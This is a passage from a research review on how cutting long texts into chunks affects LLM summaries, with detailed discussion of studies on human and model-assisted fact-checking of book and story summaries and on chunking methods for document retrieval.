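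The poor results with very small chunks are consistent with cuts doing harm, but small chunks also make merging harder. With 1,000-token chunks, the final step had to combine 128 summaries. Merging capacity can affect results by itself. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports that a small model merging passages of the source text scored higher when a merging step allowed up to 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

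It is also uncertain how much better the best summaries really were, because ROUGE scores depend on length and the instructions that Xu and colleagues print for this task set no length limit. A chunk size might have scored well because it happened to produce summaries of about the right length.

When the task was to name a hidden speaker in a script, by contrast, Llama's accuracy rose with chunk size, from 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 0.13 with chunks of 32,000 and 0.18 with the uncut text. Fewer cuts helped because the clues were scattered. This looks like a partition effect, although even the score for the uncut text was low.

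### Where the placement effect belongs

The partition effect belongs in ρ_task. Xu and colleagues put the position of the boundaries there too, in an appendix that explains why they used equal chunks. The factor can then be divided again. Let ρ_best be the highest task fidelity that any arrangement of the same number of cuts could achieve. Then

ρ_task = ρ_best × (ρ_task / ρ_best),

where ρ_best reflects the partition effect and the ratio in brackets reflects the placement effect. If ρ_task is 0.80 and better cuts would raise it to 0.88, the placement factor is 0.80/0.88, or about 0.91. Moving the cuts would then raise the whole system's score from 0.684 to 0.752, if the other factors stayed the same.

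This division depends on what counts as a perfect chunk summary. In the cycling contract, the second chunk opens with "It lapses on 30 September". Someone who knew the whole contract would keep that sentence, and an ideal merger could then attach the date to the permission. If that summary is the standard, the task loss is zero and omitting the date is a model error. But a summarizer that has only the second chunk has little reason to keep a sentence about an unnamed "it". Likewise, only someone who knew the mystery's ending would include the clock in a summary of chapter 1. Xu and colleagues define the perfect outputs as optimal within a set format or length, which leaves open whether the summarizer knows the rest of the text. To keep both effects in ρ_task, "perfect" has to mean the best summary anyone could write from the chunk alone.

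Even then, ρ_task includes more than broken links. A strict length limit can force a perfect chunk summary to drop something important even when every related passage is in the same chunk. Larger chunks make this worse if the limit stays the same.

Xu and colleagues tested placement only indirectly, by letting neighboring chunks share 1,000 tokens, which should undo most of the damage from badly placed cuts. With this overlap, Llama's summarization score rose from 0.24 to 0.25 for chunks of 16,000 tokens but fell from 0.23 to 0.19 for chunks of 4,000. For one set of questions, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with the larger chunks.

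Xu and colleagues take this to mean that their conclusions don't depend on exactly where the boundaries fall. It does suggest that placement had little effect on these scores. However, the merging step also had to handle repeated and possibly conflicting accounts of the shared passages, which could have canceled out a real benefit. The researchers avoided cutting at natural breaks because that would have changed the chunks' lengths as well as their positions.

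### Whole books in a single pass

Many models can now take in a whole book, but researchers and programmers still cut books up. An example in Chang and colleagues' code uses chunks of 150,000 tokens for Claude 3 Opus, a size that would cut their average book once. In 2025, *BookAsSumQA* again used both of their methods to summarize books. Cutting also lets a program process many chunks at once and use a cheaper model for them, as Xu and colleagues point out.

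Summarizing a book in a single pass avoids cuts but can still lose a great deal. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 famous books, both from the full text and from memory alone. For each book, a model compared each of five full-text summaries with each of five summaries from memory and judged which was more complete. On average, the full-text summaries were judged more complete. But for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book at close to 600,000 tokens, the summaries from memory were judged more complete in more than 20 of the 25 comparisons for some combinations of summarizer and judge.

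In those cases, having the complete novel apparently made the summary less complete. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models overlooked material in the middle of the text. However, the judge didn't check accuracy, so invented events could have made a summary seem more complete. The test included no chunked summaries, so it can't show whether cutting would have helped. Still, a summary of the uncut text may be far from ideal, so the harm of cutting has to be measured against what the same model achieves in one pass.

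In *NexusSum*, Kim and Kim (2025) made such a comparison with film scripts averaging about 40,000 tokens. Their system rewrites dialogue as prose, summarizes chunks of eight scenes, joins the chunk summaries, and then shortens the result toward a target length. They scored each version with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a human-written summary.

| Method, all with Mistral Large | BERTScore |
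|---|---|
| Whole script in one pass | 54.8 |
| Dialogue rewritten, then one pass | 57.3 |
| Dialogue rewritten, then summarized in chunks | 62.1 |
| Full system, with shortening | 65.7 |

The second and third rows differ only in how the model summarized the rewritten script, and chunking scored almost five points higher. Part of that gain may come from length, because joining many chunk summaries probably produced a longer text than a single pass did. Using complete scenes as chunks may also have limited the placement effect. On books, the full system scored 70.7 and the single pass 46.4, but the average book was about 159,000 tokens long, so the model may not have received all of it in the single pass.

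Questions with known answers are better suited to detecting a lost exception or a mistaken identity than BERTScore or a judgment of completeness, neither of which would do so reliably. In *ChunkRank* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about documents that all fit in its 200,000-token window. Reading the whole document worked better than reading it in chunks when the answer required combining several passages, but the two worked about equally well when one passage contained the answer.

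A partition effect would produce this result, which appeared with a much newer model than Claude 2 or GPT-4o. The chunked system may exaggerate the effect, because it used the first chunk that produced an answer and never combined evidence from different chunks. A merging step could have recovered some of the answers if the output from each chunk had included its part of the evidence.

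## What checkers miss when they have the whole text

People can miss errors in a summary even when they have the complete source. Some of the errors that get past a node-level check would therefore also get past a check against the whole text, and blaming chunk boundaries for all of them would exaggerate the harm. Two studies from 2024 suggest how large that share might be. One used stories short enough to need no cutting, and the other used whole books and people who had already read them.

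### Short stories that nobody had to cut

Subbiah and colleagues collected 32 stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit, then asked three language models to summarize each one. The stories averaged 767 words, or about 1,000 tokens, so the models and the checkers could read each one in full.

The pass rate varied widely with who did the checking. In a preliminary test, groups of four people judged whether each summary was faithful, and a summary passed if at least three of them accepted it. Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, freelancers from Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45% when they did the same task. In the labels the researchers later agreed on together, 55% of the summaries passed.

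For the main study, three Upwork workers judged every sentence of all 96 summaries and explained each rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. The workers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, and found 35 unfaithful summaries. Subbiah and colleagues then checked these labels in two more ways, although researchers usually treat labels with that much agreement as correct.

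Three of the researchers, acting as experts, judged the summaries without seeing the workers' labels. At first all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and they discussed the others until they reached a verdict. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the workers had passed, but passed 11 that the workers had caught.

In the other check, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary and gave reasons. Three new workers wrote whether they agreed with each suggestion, then judged the summary. They flagged 36 summaries that the sentence-by-sentence workers had passed. The published scores imply that the researchers upheld 21 of these flags and rejected 15. The experts had already found 15 of the 21, so GPT-4's suggestions added six, for a total of 60 unfaithful summaries.

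| Who checked | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Workers judging each sentence | 35 |
| Experts | 43 |
| Workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 |

The 15 rejected flags show that a false suggestion can persuade people. In one story, the narrator says Margaret Scott "cursed my father, with me as the vessel". GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call the narrator a victim of the curse, and the workers agreed, reasoning that the father was its target. But the narrator also says Margaret "cursed me to this life", so the summary was right.

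### Agreement without detection

Kappa measures how well checkers agree with each other, so it does not detect errors that they all miss. Suppose 100 sentences include 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. If three checkers each flag only the 10 obvious errors, their kappa is 1, even though they have missed half the errors.

In one of the stories, a man asks a woman to be his valentine, spends the day dreaming about her and keeps repeating that her heart is his. At the end he kills her and eats her heart. The ending changes the meaning of the opening, so a summary that begins with a man who dreams of finding love misrepresents him, but the workers who judged it sentence by sentence accepted it. In the summary of a chunked novel, this error would have looked like a clear partition effect, but this whole story fits on a page.

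The errors that only some groups caught often involved small details or slight changes in meaning. In one story, a man rejects the main character and his husband insults her, but the summary has one man do both. Only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions caught this.

Such errors may be becoming more common as models improve. All three sentence-by-sentence workers caught the error in 9 of the 15 unfaithful summaries they found from older models, but in only 5 of the 20 from newer models such as GPT-4. The older and newer models summarized different stories, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

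### The baseline to subtract

The workers who checked sentence by sentence missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries (42%), although they had the complete story. If a node-level check of chunked summaries missed 60% of the unfaithful ones, the cuts could account for only about 18 percentage points of that. The summarizer's errors need a similar correction, because 60 of the 96 summaries (63%) were unfaithful even though the stories had not been cut.

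These stories are a reasonable baseline for checking a leaf because they are about as long as one. OpenAI's leaves were about 600 tokens, and later systems often used about 2,000. But amateur stories with twist endings may be harder to summarize and check than an ordinary passage of a novel, so the true baseline for novels could be lower.

It could also be higher, because the list of 60 may be incomplete. The workers caught 24 of the 43 unfaithful summaries that the experts found, or 56%. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, there were about 63 in total. The real number is probably larger, since an error that one group misses is likely to be hard for the others to catch too.

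### Books and people who had read them

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, to avoid the cost of having people read whole books. Five models summarized each of 26 books by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims. Someone who had read the book then judged each claim and could search the text. Checking the five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours.

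| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.4% |

The table cannot show the effect of splitting a book into chunks, because the chunk size changed with the model. Claude 3 Opus often had the entire book in one chunk, but it may also have been a better summarizer. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims despite a nearly fiftyfold difference in chunk size, but other differences between the models could have masked an effect.

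Only four or five of the 130 summaries were entirely faithful. Even when a high percentage of claims are faithful, most summaries contain at least one mistake. Claude 3 Opus's summaries averaged about 23 claims, and if each claim had an independent 91% chance of being faithful, only about 11% of the summaries (0.91²³) would be entirely faithful.

The readers may also have missed errors. For two books, Kim and colleagues recruited a second reader, who gave the same label as the first to 91% of 115 claims. Most claims are faithful, so chance alone would produce about 77% agreement, and the kappa was only 0.62. As the short stories showed, even a much higher kappa would not prove that the readers had caught the errors.

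### What it takes to refute a claim

Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 of the unfaithful claims. Refuting half of them required indirect reasoning, and the book directly contradicted another 37%. The rest depended on subjective judgments or information from outside the book.

Some false claims are hard to refute because no passage contradicts them. In a summary of R.F. Kuang's *Yellowface*, a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold the writer's manuscript. According to the reader, this never happens. A person has to know the whole book or search it thoroughly to be sure of that.

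A node-level check may work better for invented scenes like this one. If the model invented the confrontation while summarizing a leaf, a checker has only a few pages to search. If the model added it during a merge, the lower summaries will not mention it. *VeriTrail (2025)* uses regenerated summaries of the same books to trace claims back through the tree, which could help locate the step where an error began.

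A node-level check is less suited to claims about the state of a character or a relationship, which made up 39% of the unfaithful claims. One summary of Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals* described Roman Kitt as under pressure from his father to join the family business. The reader replied that the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. A leaf that shows the father being overbearing might seem to support the summary if the bribery comes in another chapter.

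### What the summaries left out

A list of claims cannot show what a summary leaves out, so Kim and colleagues also asked readers for general comments. Readers complained of important omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries, 65% of GPT-4's and Mixtral's, 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. For each model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked key events. These figures are probably underestimates, since the researchers did not ask readers to list everything missing.

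Large chunks did not prevent omissions. At least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and about 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's gave too much weight to the end of the book at the expense of the beginning. Most or all of a book fit in a single chunk, so broken links between chunks cannot be the main cause of the uneven coverage.

Some models summarized the acknowledgments or the author's biography as part of the story, a fault that did sometimes depend on where a cut fell. The program ended every chunk with a complete sentence, so the chunks came out slightly short, and the leftover text could form a brief final chunk containing only this material. One summary dwelt on the digital age, which the book doesn't cover, apparently because the author's social media accounts appeared on the last pages.

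For every model except Claude 3 Opus, text before and after the story affected between 19% and 35% of summaries. This was partly due to where the cuts fell, since keeping isolated text with the last chapter might have helped the model recognize that it wasn't part of the story. Deleting this text before summarizing would be simpler than moving the cut.

### Automatic checks with the whole book

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the readers. For seven of the books, they asked a model to judge claims one at a time as faithful or unfaithful. The readers had rejected 69 of the 723 claims. A program that rejected every claim would get an F1 score of 0.17 for finding the unfaithful ones. Claude 3 Opus, with the whole book as context, scored 0.58, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39.

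GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.26 when it received only the passages readers had quoted as evidence. The passages often used "he" or "she" where the claim used a name, and many made sense only to someone who knew the story. A checker can therefore have the right passage but lack the context to use it.

Automatic checkers have improved since then. *LongNovel* reports their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a checker catches and the share of faithful ones it accepts. Guessing gives 0.50. On novels of about 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.83, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.67. On novels of about 16,000 tokens, they scored 0.79, 0.79 and 0.76, so GPT-5.2 and Claude did worse on the longer novels, while DeepSeek did slightly better.

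The test is easier than finding every false claim because the researchers planted many of the errors, and a summary with minor faults could still count as faithful. The test also included only 100 summaries at the longest length, so DeepSeek's true score could plausibly be from 0.75 to 0.90.

*LongNovel* doesn't give a comparable rate for people. Two annotators checked about 200 of the labels by comparing a faithful summary with an unfaithful one, and their agreement was 0.90. But someone who uses a summary normally has only one and doesn't know whether it contains an error.

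### How faithful are newer summaries?

No study appears to have repeated the claim-by-claim reading of whole books with 2026 models. Existing measurements differ too much from *FABLES* to show a trend. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* reports that between 15% and 67% of the sentences in book-length summaries were faithful, depending on the model and the kind of content. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best. These figures are lower than those in *FABLES*, but a sentence can contain several claims and may be judged unfaithful because of one.

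*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human-written summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on texts that included Chinese web novels. People rated the human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness on scales from 1 to 5. These differences are averages across five collections of texts, and they don't measure how many false statements a summary contains.

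The raters agreed well, but the researchers had selected for agreement. They reminded raters of the guidelines when agreement fell below 0.70 and excluded anyone whose ratings correlated too weakly with the others'. Excluding people this way removes careless raters, but it could also remove someone who notices subtle errors the others miss.

People may also pass a summary even after noticing a mistake in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people accept a summary when most of it is right, even if the instructions say to reject a summary with any false statement. They had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four existing collections. In two collections, people's verdicts matched the average of the sentence judgments more closely than they matched the strict rule, whichever model did the judging. In the other two, this was true for three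 of the five models.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the collection. In a sample, a human reviewer confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful.

Judging each sentence separately should reduce this bias, but as the results from the Reddit stories show, it is only a partial remedy.

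Checkers also reject true statements. For *Real-World Summarization (2025)*, specialists reviewed a sample of the errors that crowd workers had marked in short texts written from longer descriptions, and found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. One group of workers made this mistake more often. The researchers suspected that these workers had longer sources and marked facts they could not quickly find. If so, longer sources could lead to more false alarms as well as more missed errors.

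### Whether critiques help

Having a model point out possible errors helped checkers in OpenAI's 2022 experiments with critiques. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, from Google DeepMind, also proposes this kind of help, but warns that a person who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, in which case the human check would add little.

Subbiah and colleagues tried several kinds of help on 33 of the story summaries. The table shows the results measured against their final list of unfaithful summaries. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

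| Help from a model | Unfaithful summaries caught, out of 25 | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged, out of 8 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 74% |
| A critique of the summary | 9 | 3 | 49% |
| One possible error, with arguments for and against | 16 | 3 | 63% |
| Several possible errors, each requiring a written response | 21 | 1 | 86% |

Workers who read a critique did worse than those without help, and no better than guessing. In one critique, Claude correctly noted that a character agrees to go to rehab later than the summary says, but called this minor and the summary otherwise consistent, which gave the worker a reason to stop looking. Workers given a list of possible errors instead had several specific things to check and had to explain their decision on each.

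These numbers are small, and different workers took part in each version. The method in the last row also had an advantage, because the researchers had added the errors found with it to the final list. The results still suggest that the form of the help matters more than whether a model provides it.

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people used web searches to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

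Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the people could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate.

Quoted evidence is probably less useful for checking a novel's summary than for checking a simple fact, such as when a bridge opened. Half of the false claims in *FABLES* required indirect reasoning to disprove, and the model that received only the readers' quotations did badly at checking claims.

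Model suggestions have also revealed errors in news summaries that people had already checked. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked a model to suggest as many errors as possible and then reviewed its suggestions. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labeled consistent with their sources, 128 contained errors.

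However, reviewers who see a model's reasons may accept too many of them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reexamined news summaries where two models and the original human labels did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the human label, the two reviewers sided with the models in 70 of 84 cases. They did not defer automatically, since in one of the two collections they rejected GPT-5 Mini's verdict in 11 of the 12 cases where it alone disagreed. But they had read the models' reasons before deciding, so some of the 70 corrections could be persuasive mistakes like the one about the curse.

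These experiments concerned false statements, so they don't show whether a model can help people notice omissions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models often reported missing details as errors even when told to check only the statements in the summary. This behavior was a fault in their test, but it could help someone looking for an exception or end date that the summary left out.

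## Experiments that change only where the cuts fall

People miss errors even in summaries of uncut text, so the harm from badly placed cuts can be seen only by comparing two otherwise identical runs. In the experiment needed, the same model summarizes the same text twice, with the same number and lengths of chunks, and only the positions of the boundaries change.

An experiment can change only where the cuts fall by shuffling the chunk lengths. Suppose a story has three scenes of 1,900, 1,200 and 1,600 tokens. Cutting at the scene breaks puts the boundaries at tokens 1,900 and 3,100. A control version could reorder the lengths to 1,200, 1,600 and 1,900, which moves the boundaries to tokens 1,200 and 2,800. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a similar control, random cuts that produced about the same spread of chunk lengths as cuts based on meaning. In 26 stories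 that already had their clauses marked, the cuts based on meaning recovered 73% of the clauses exactly, and the random cuts recovered less than 2%. The test didn't involve summaries, but it suggests that two sets of chunks can have similar lengths and little else in common.

A full experiment would also include a summary of the uncut text and several shifted sets of cuts for each text, because OpenAI's runs with different random seeds showed that summaries vary whenever the cuts move. One group of people would then do node-level checks and another would do whole-text checks. The extra errors in the shifted versions would measure the placement effect, and those caught only by the whole-text group would measure how much placement weakens oversight.

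### How searching differs from summarizing

Most of the controlled evidence comes from another task, document retrieval. A retrieval system cuts documents into chunks and represents each chunk as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. It represents a user's question the same way and returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model may then write an answer from those chunks.

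A retrieval system can use the question to ignore most of the text and to return separated chunks together. Suppose the contract is cut after sentence 4, and someone asks when the cycling club's permission ends. A search could return both halves, so the model would see the permission and the end date together. A summarizer condenses each half before combining them, so a cut that does no harm in retrieval can still ruin a summary.

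Conversely, a cut that leaves two subjects in one chunk can hide a fact from a search, although a summarizer might handle both subjects easily. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that when a text covers several themes, a single list of numbers captures the main ones and blurs the details.

### Why the chunks must be the same length

Longer chunks leave fewer links broken wherever the cuts fall, so a method that happens to produce them can appear to cut in better places. Many comparisons have this problem. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), cutting by document structure produced 911 chunks, cutting at a fixed size produced 4,014, and cutting by meaning produced 10,685. On average, the structural chunks were roughly four times as long as the fixed-size ones and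 twelve times as long as the semantic ones.

The same problem affects a much larger comparison. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, tested 36 ways of cutting documents in six subjects, with five programs for turning chunks into numbers. For each question, a language model graded the top five chunks 0, 1 or 2 according to how well they supported the correct answer. The researchers combined the grades into a score called nDCG, or normalized discounted cumulative gain:

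DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), and nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the ideal ranking),

where gᵢ is the grade of the chunk in position i. Lower positions count for less. If the grades are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0, DCG is 2/1 + 1/2 = 2.5. If the best grades that any cutting method obtained for that question were 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the ideal DCG is about 4.19 and nDCG is 0.60.

Groups of two paragraphs did best, with an average of 0.459, while windows of a fixed number of characters scored 0.244. Much of that gap probably comes from length, because the fixed windows were only 100 characters long, or about 17 words. The top grade required a chunk to support the answer "directly and completely", which few fragments of that size could do wherever they began. Windows that varied between 50 and 200 tokens scored 0.441, nearly as high as the paragraph groups.

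### A comparison with matched lengths and a placebo

In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) controlled for chunk length. They used 200 long Wikipedia articles with 951 questions written by a language model, and 1,585 research papers on language processing with 4,303 questions from human readers. A model read each document without its headings and divided it into sections. A program then split sections that were too long and merged ones that were too short. For comparison, the researchers also cut each document into windows whose target length was the average length of its section chunks. Both kinds of chunk averaged about 250 tokens, with less than five tokens between the averages.

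Besides using matched windows to test the effect of the cuts, they tested whether it helps to put a chunk's title and section headings in front of it. Adding any text changes the list of numbers that represents the chunk, so an improvement might have nothing to do with what the headings say. As a placebo, they used real headings from a different document, with the same format and number of levels.

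The score was a version of nDCG that credits each chunk for the share of the evidence it contains that higher-ranked chunks do not. The table shows the main results. Its two approximate figures come from published differences.

| Where the cuts fell | Text added to each chunk | Wikipedia | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | None | about 0.36 | 0.098 |
| Fixed length | A model's description of the context | about 0.39 | 0.114 |
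| Sections found by a model | None | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Sections found by a model | Another document's headings (placebo) | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| Sections found by a model | The chunk's own headings | 0.413 | 0.125 |
| The author's own sections | None | 0.417 | 0.120 |

Moving the cuts from fixed positions to section breaks raised the score by 0.041 (about 11%) on Wikipedia and 0.019 (about 19%) on the papers. These gains were two to four times as large as the gains from the headings.

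However, that comparison was not one of the four that the researchers had committed to in advance, and they give no margin of error for it. The four were these:

- **Sections with headings against fixed windows with descriptions.** Sections scored 0.022 higher on Wikipedia (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.038) and 0.012 higher on the papers (0.006 to 0.018).
- **Real headings against the placebo.** Real headings scored 0.010 and 0.016 higher, so their content mattered.
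- **The author's sections against the model's, both with headings.** The author's scored 0.013 higher on Wikipedia. On the papers, the difference of 0.001 was not statistically significant.
- **Searching for sections first, then for chunks within them.** This scored 0.033 and 0.015 lower than searching all the chunks at once.

Kuehlkamp and colleagues describe these effects as small. They measured each one as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across questions. Three gains were statistically significant on at least one collection, and where they were significant they ranged from 0.06 to 0.11. With effects this small, chance influences the result on any single question far more than the treatment does.

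The fixed windows ended with complete sentences, so the test didn't measure the effect of cutting mid-sentence. The researchers also matched only the average lengths, so the section chunks may have varied more in length than the windows, which could have helped or hurt the section chunks.

The scoring method also limits what we can conclude about summaries from the result. It compares each ranking with the best ranking possible for that particular set of chunks. If a cut puts 60% of the evidence in one chunk and 40% in the next, and the search returns those chunks first and second, the score is a perfect 1. The researchers intended this, so that a method wouldn't lose points merely for cutting in different places. But a cut between a permission and its end date wouldn't lower the score either, provided the search found both.

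The table also shows that, without headings, the author's sections scored only 0.014 and 0.003 higher than the model's. Any reasonable division into sections seems to have provided most of the benefit, but about three quarters of the model's chunks were identical to the author's, which left little room for a difference.

### Topic cuts and stitched documents

Many retrieval systems look for breaks by comparing the meanings of neighboring sentences, much as the segmenters described earlier do. *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?* (Qu, Bao and Tu, 2024) tested two methods based on meaning against chunks with a fixed number of sentences. The first split the text wherever neighboring sentences differed enough in meaning. The second grouped similar sentences, even if they were not adjacent.

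Most documents in their standard test collections were too short to need cutting, so for six of the ten collections the researchers stitched short, unrelated documents into longer ones of about 100 sentences. The table shows each method's F1 score, out of 100, for finding the right documents in the two stitched collections with the largest gains and in all four unstitched ones.

| Collection | Stitched? | Fixed number of sentences | Cut where meaning changes |
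|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Yes | 43.8 | 63.9 |
| Miracl | Yes | 69.5 | 81.9 |
| HotpotQA | No | 90.6 | 87.4 |
| MSMARCO | No | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| ConditionalQA | No | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Qasper | No | 91.0 | 89.3 |

On the other four stitched collections, the two methods scored within one point of each other. NQ and Miracl had the shortest original documents, so their stitched texts contained the most changes of subject.

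Stitching favors topic-based cutting because each join is an abrupt change of subject. If an article about volcanoes runs into one about tax law, the meaning changes sharply from one sentence to the next, and a cut there restores the original articles. A fixed-length cutter will often put the end of one article and the start of the next in the same chunk. Cutting at the join also can't break a link, because nothing in the tax article depends on the volcano article. In an ordinary document, topics often shift gradually, and the paragraph after a break may answer a question raised earlier.

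Kuehlkamp and colleagues credit the point about stitching to a later study, but the results that support it come from Qu and colleagues, who also tested whether each method found the sentences containing the evidence and whether a model wrote good answers from the chunks. Fixed-length chunking was best at finding the evidence in three of five collections, by small margins, and answer quality was almost the same across methods. The researchers chose the best settings for each method and collection, so chunk lengths differed here as well.

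Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026) compared eight methods and found that the expensive ones rarely gave consistent gains. *Meta-Chunking* (2024), however, which did keep chunk lengths consistent, reports better results when a language model helped choose the cuts than when simple rules or sentence similarity determined them. The failures of "semantic" cutting are also weak evidence about cutting at real discourse units, because semantic chunking programs often don't find those units. The program tested for *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) located chapter breaks in eight books with an F1 of about 0.11 at best, even with a tolerance of five sentences. It proposed far too many breaks because it was designed to produce short passages.

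Novels seemed to be an exception. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, tested LumberChunker, a program that asks a language model where the topic shifts between paragraphs. With one of their systems, LumberChunker scored 0.469 at finding documents in large collections, below fixed windows (0.485) and paragraphs (0.495). At finding a passage inside one of 100 literary works, it scored 0.564, above fixed windows (0.435) and paragraphs (0.457). It was also the best method for single books with their other three systems.

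Length may explain this result. Any chunk that overlapped the right paragraph counted as correct, which favors long chunks, and scores within books rose with chunk size. In *HiChunk*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran LumberChunker on the same 100 works and got about 394 chunks per book, or roughly 500 tokens per chunk, while the fixed windows in the other study were 256 tokens long. When Lu and colleagues limited every method to the same total amount of retrieved text, LumberChunker found 63.7% of the evidence, compared with 64.5% for fixed-length chunks. The advantage disappeared when longer chunks didn't bring in extra text, but the two studies used different models and scores, so this isn't conclusive.

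### Letting chunks overlap

Letting neighboring chunks share some text is another way to protect links near a boundary. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) compared fixed windows with and without this overlap, again keeping the total amount of retrieved text the same. On English articles, a 32-token overlap lowered the share of evidence found by 3.0 percentage points, and a 64-token overlap lowered it by 3.9. Only the second drop was clearly larger than chance. On Chinese articles, the 32-token overlap lowered the share by 0.9 points, and the 64-token overlap did not change it.

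This is probably because repeated text used up space that other evidence could have filled. A summarizer has no such limit on how many chunks it reads, though repeated passages can still displace other content in the summary. Xu and colleagues used automatic scores to get their mixed results on overlap, so it remains unclear whether overlap preserves the exceptions and pronouns it should protect.

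### Tests that scored summaries

A few researchers have varied the cuts and scored the summaries, mostly with meetings. In *Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts*, Golia and Kalita (2023) used AMI, a collection of 137 staged meetings, and a recursive summarizer built on BART, an older language model with a limit of 1,024 input tokens. When they cut at a fixed number of tokens, they noticed that the summaries often misrepresented or repeated points because the cuts fell in the middle of a speaker's idea.

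Golia and Kalita tried three alternatives to fixed cuts. One filled each chunk up to the token limit but never divided a speaker's turn. The other two also started a new chunk when the meaning of the conversation changed. Keeping turns whole worked best, improving BERTScore by 1.36% over fixed cuts. The chunks stayed nearly the same length, so this comparison tests almost only the placement of the cuts. The topic-based methods did worse, partly because a turn consisting only of "Ummm" could look like a new topic. Making the simpler one sensitive enough to cut more often lowered its scores by over 1%. According to Golia and Kalita, earlier researchers had also tried TextTiling and a related method on these meetings, and neither beat fixed cuts.

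Park, Seo and Lee (2023), in *Unsupervised Dialogue Topic Segmentation in Hyperdimensional Space*, got a more favorable result for cutting by topic. They used an unmodified BART model trained on news to summarize AMI and a second collection of meetings, ICSI. HyperSeg is their own program. The table shows ROUGE scores for single words and how accurately each method found the real topic breaks in ICSI (F1 out of 100).

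| Cuts | Summary score, AMI | Summary score, ICSI | Accuracy of breaks, ICSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.17 | – |
| Equal lengths | 0.13 | 0.22 | – |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.16 | 5.1 |
| GraphSeg | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| BERTSeg | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| CohereSeg | 0.27 | 0.15 | 7.8 |
| HyperSeg | 0.32 | 0.30 | 6.9 |

HyperSeg's summaries scored highest in both collections, but it is doubtful that better-placed cuts explain why. Summaries from random cuts scored twice as high as those from equal cuts on AMI, but lower on ICSI. On ICSI, CohereSeg found the topic breaks most accurately but had the lowest summary score, while BERTSeg found them least accurately and scored higher. Something other than the accuracy of the breaks must have influenced the scores. One possibility is the number of chunks, which could have affected the length of the summaries and therefore their ROUGE scores. Park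 and colleagues do not report keeping that number the same across methods.

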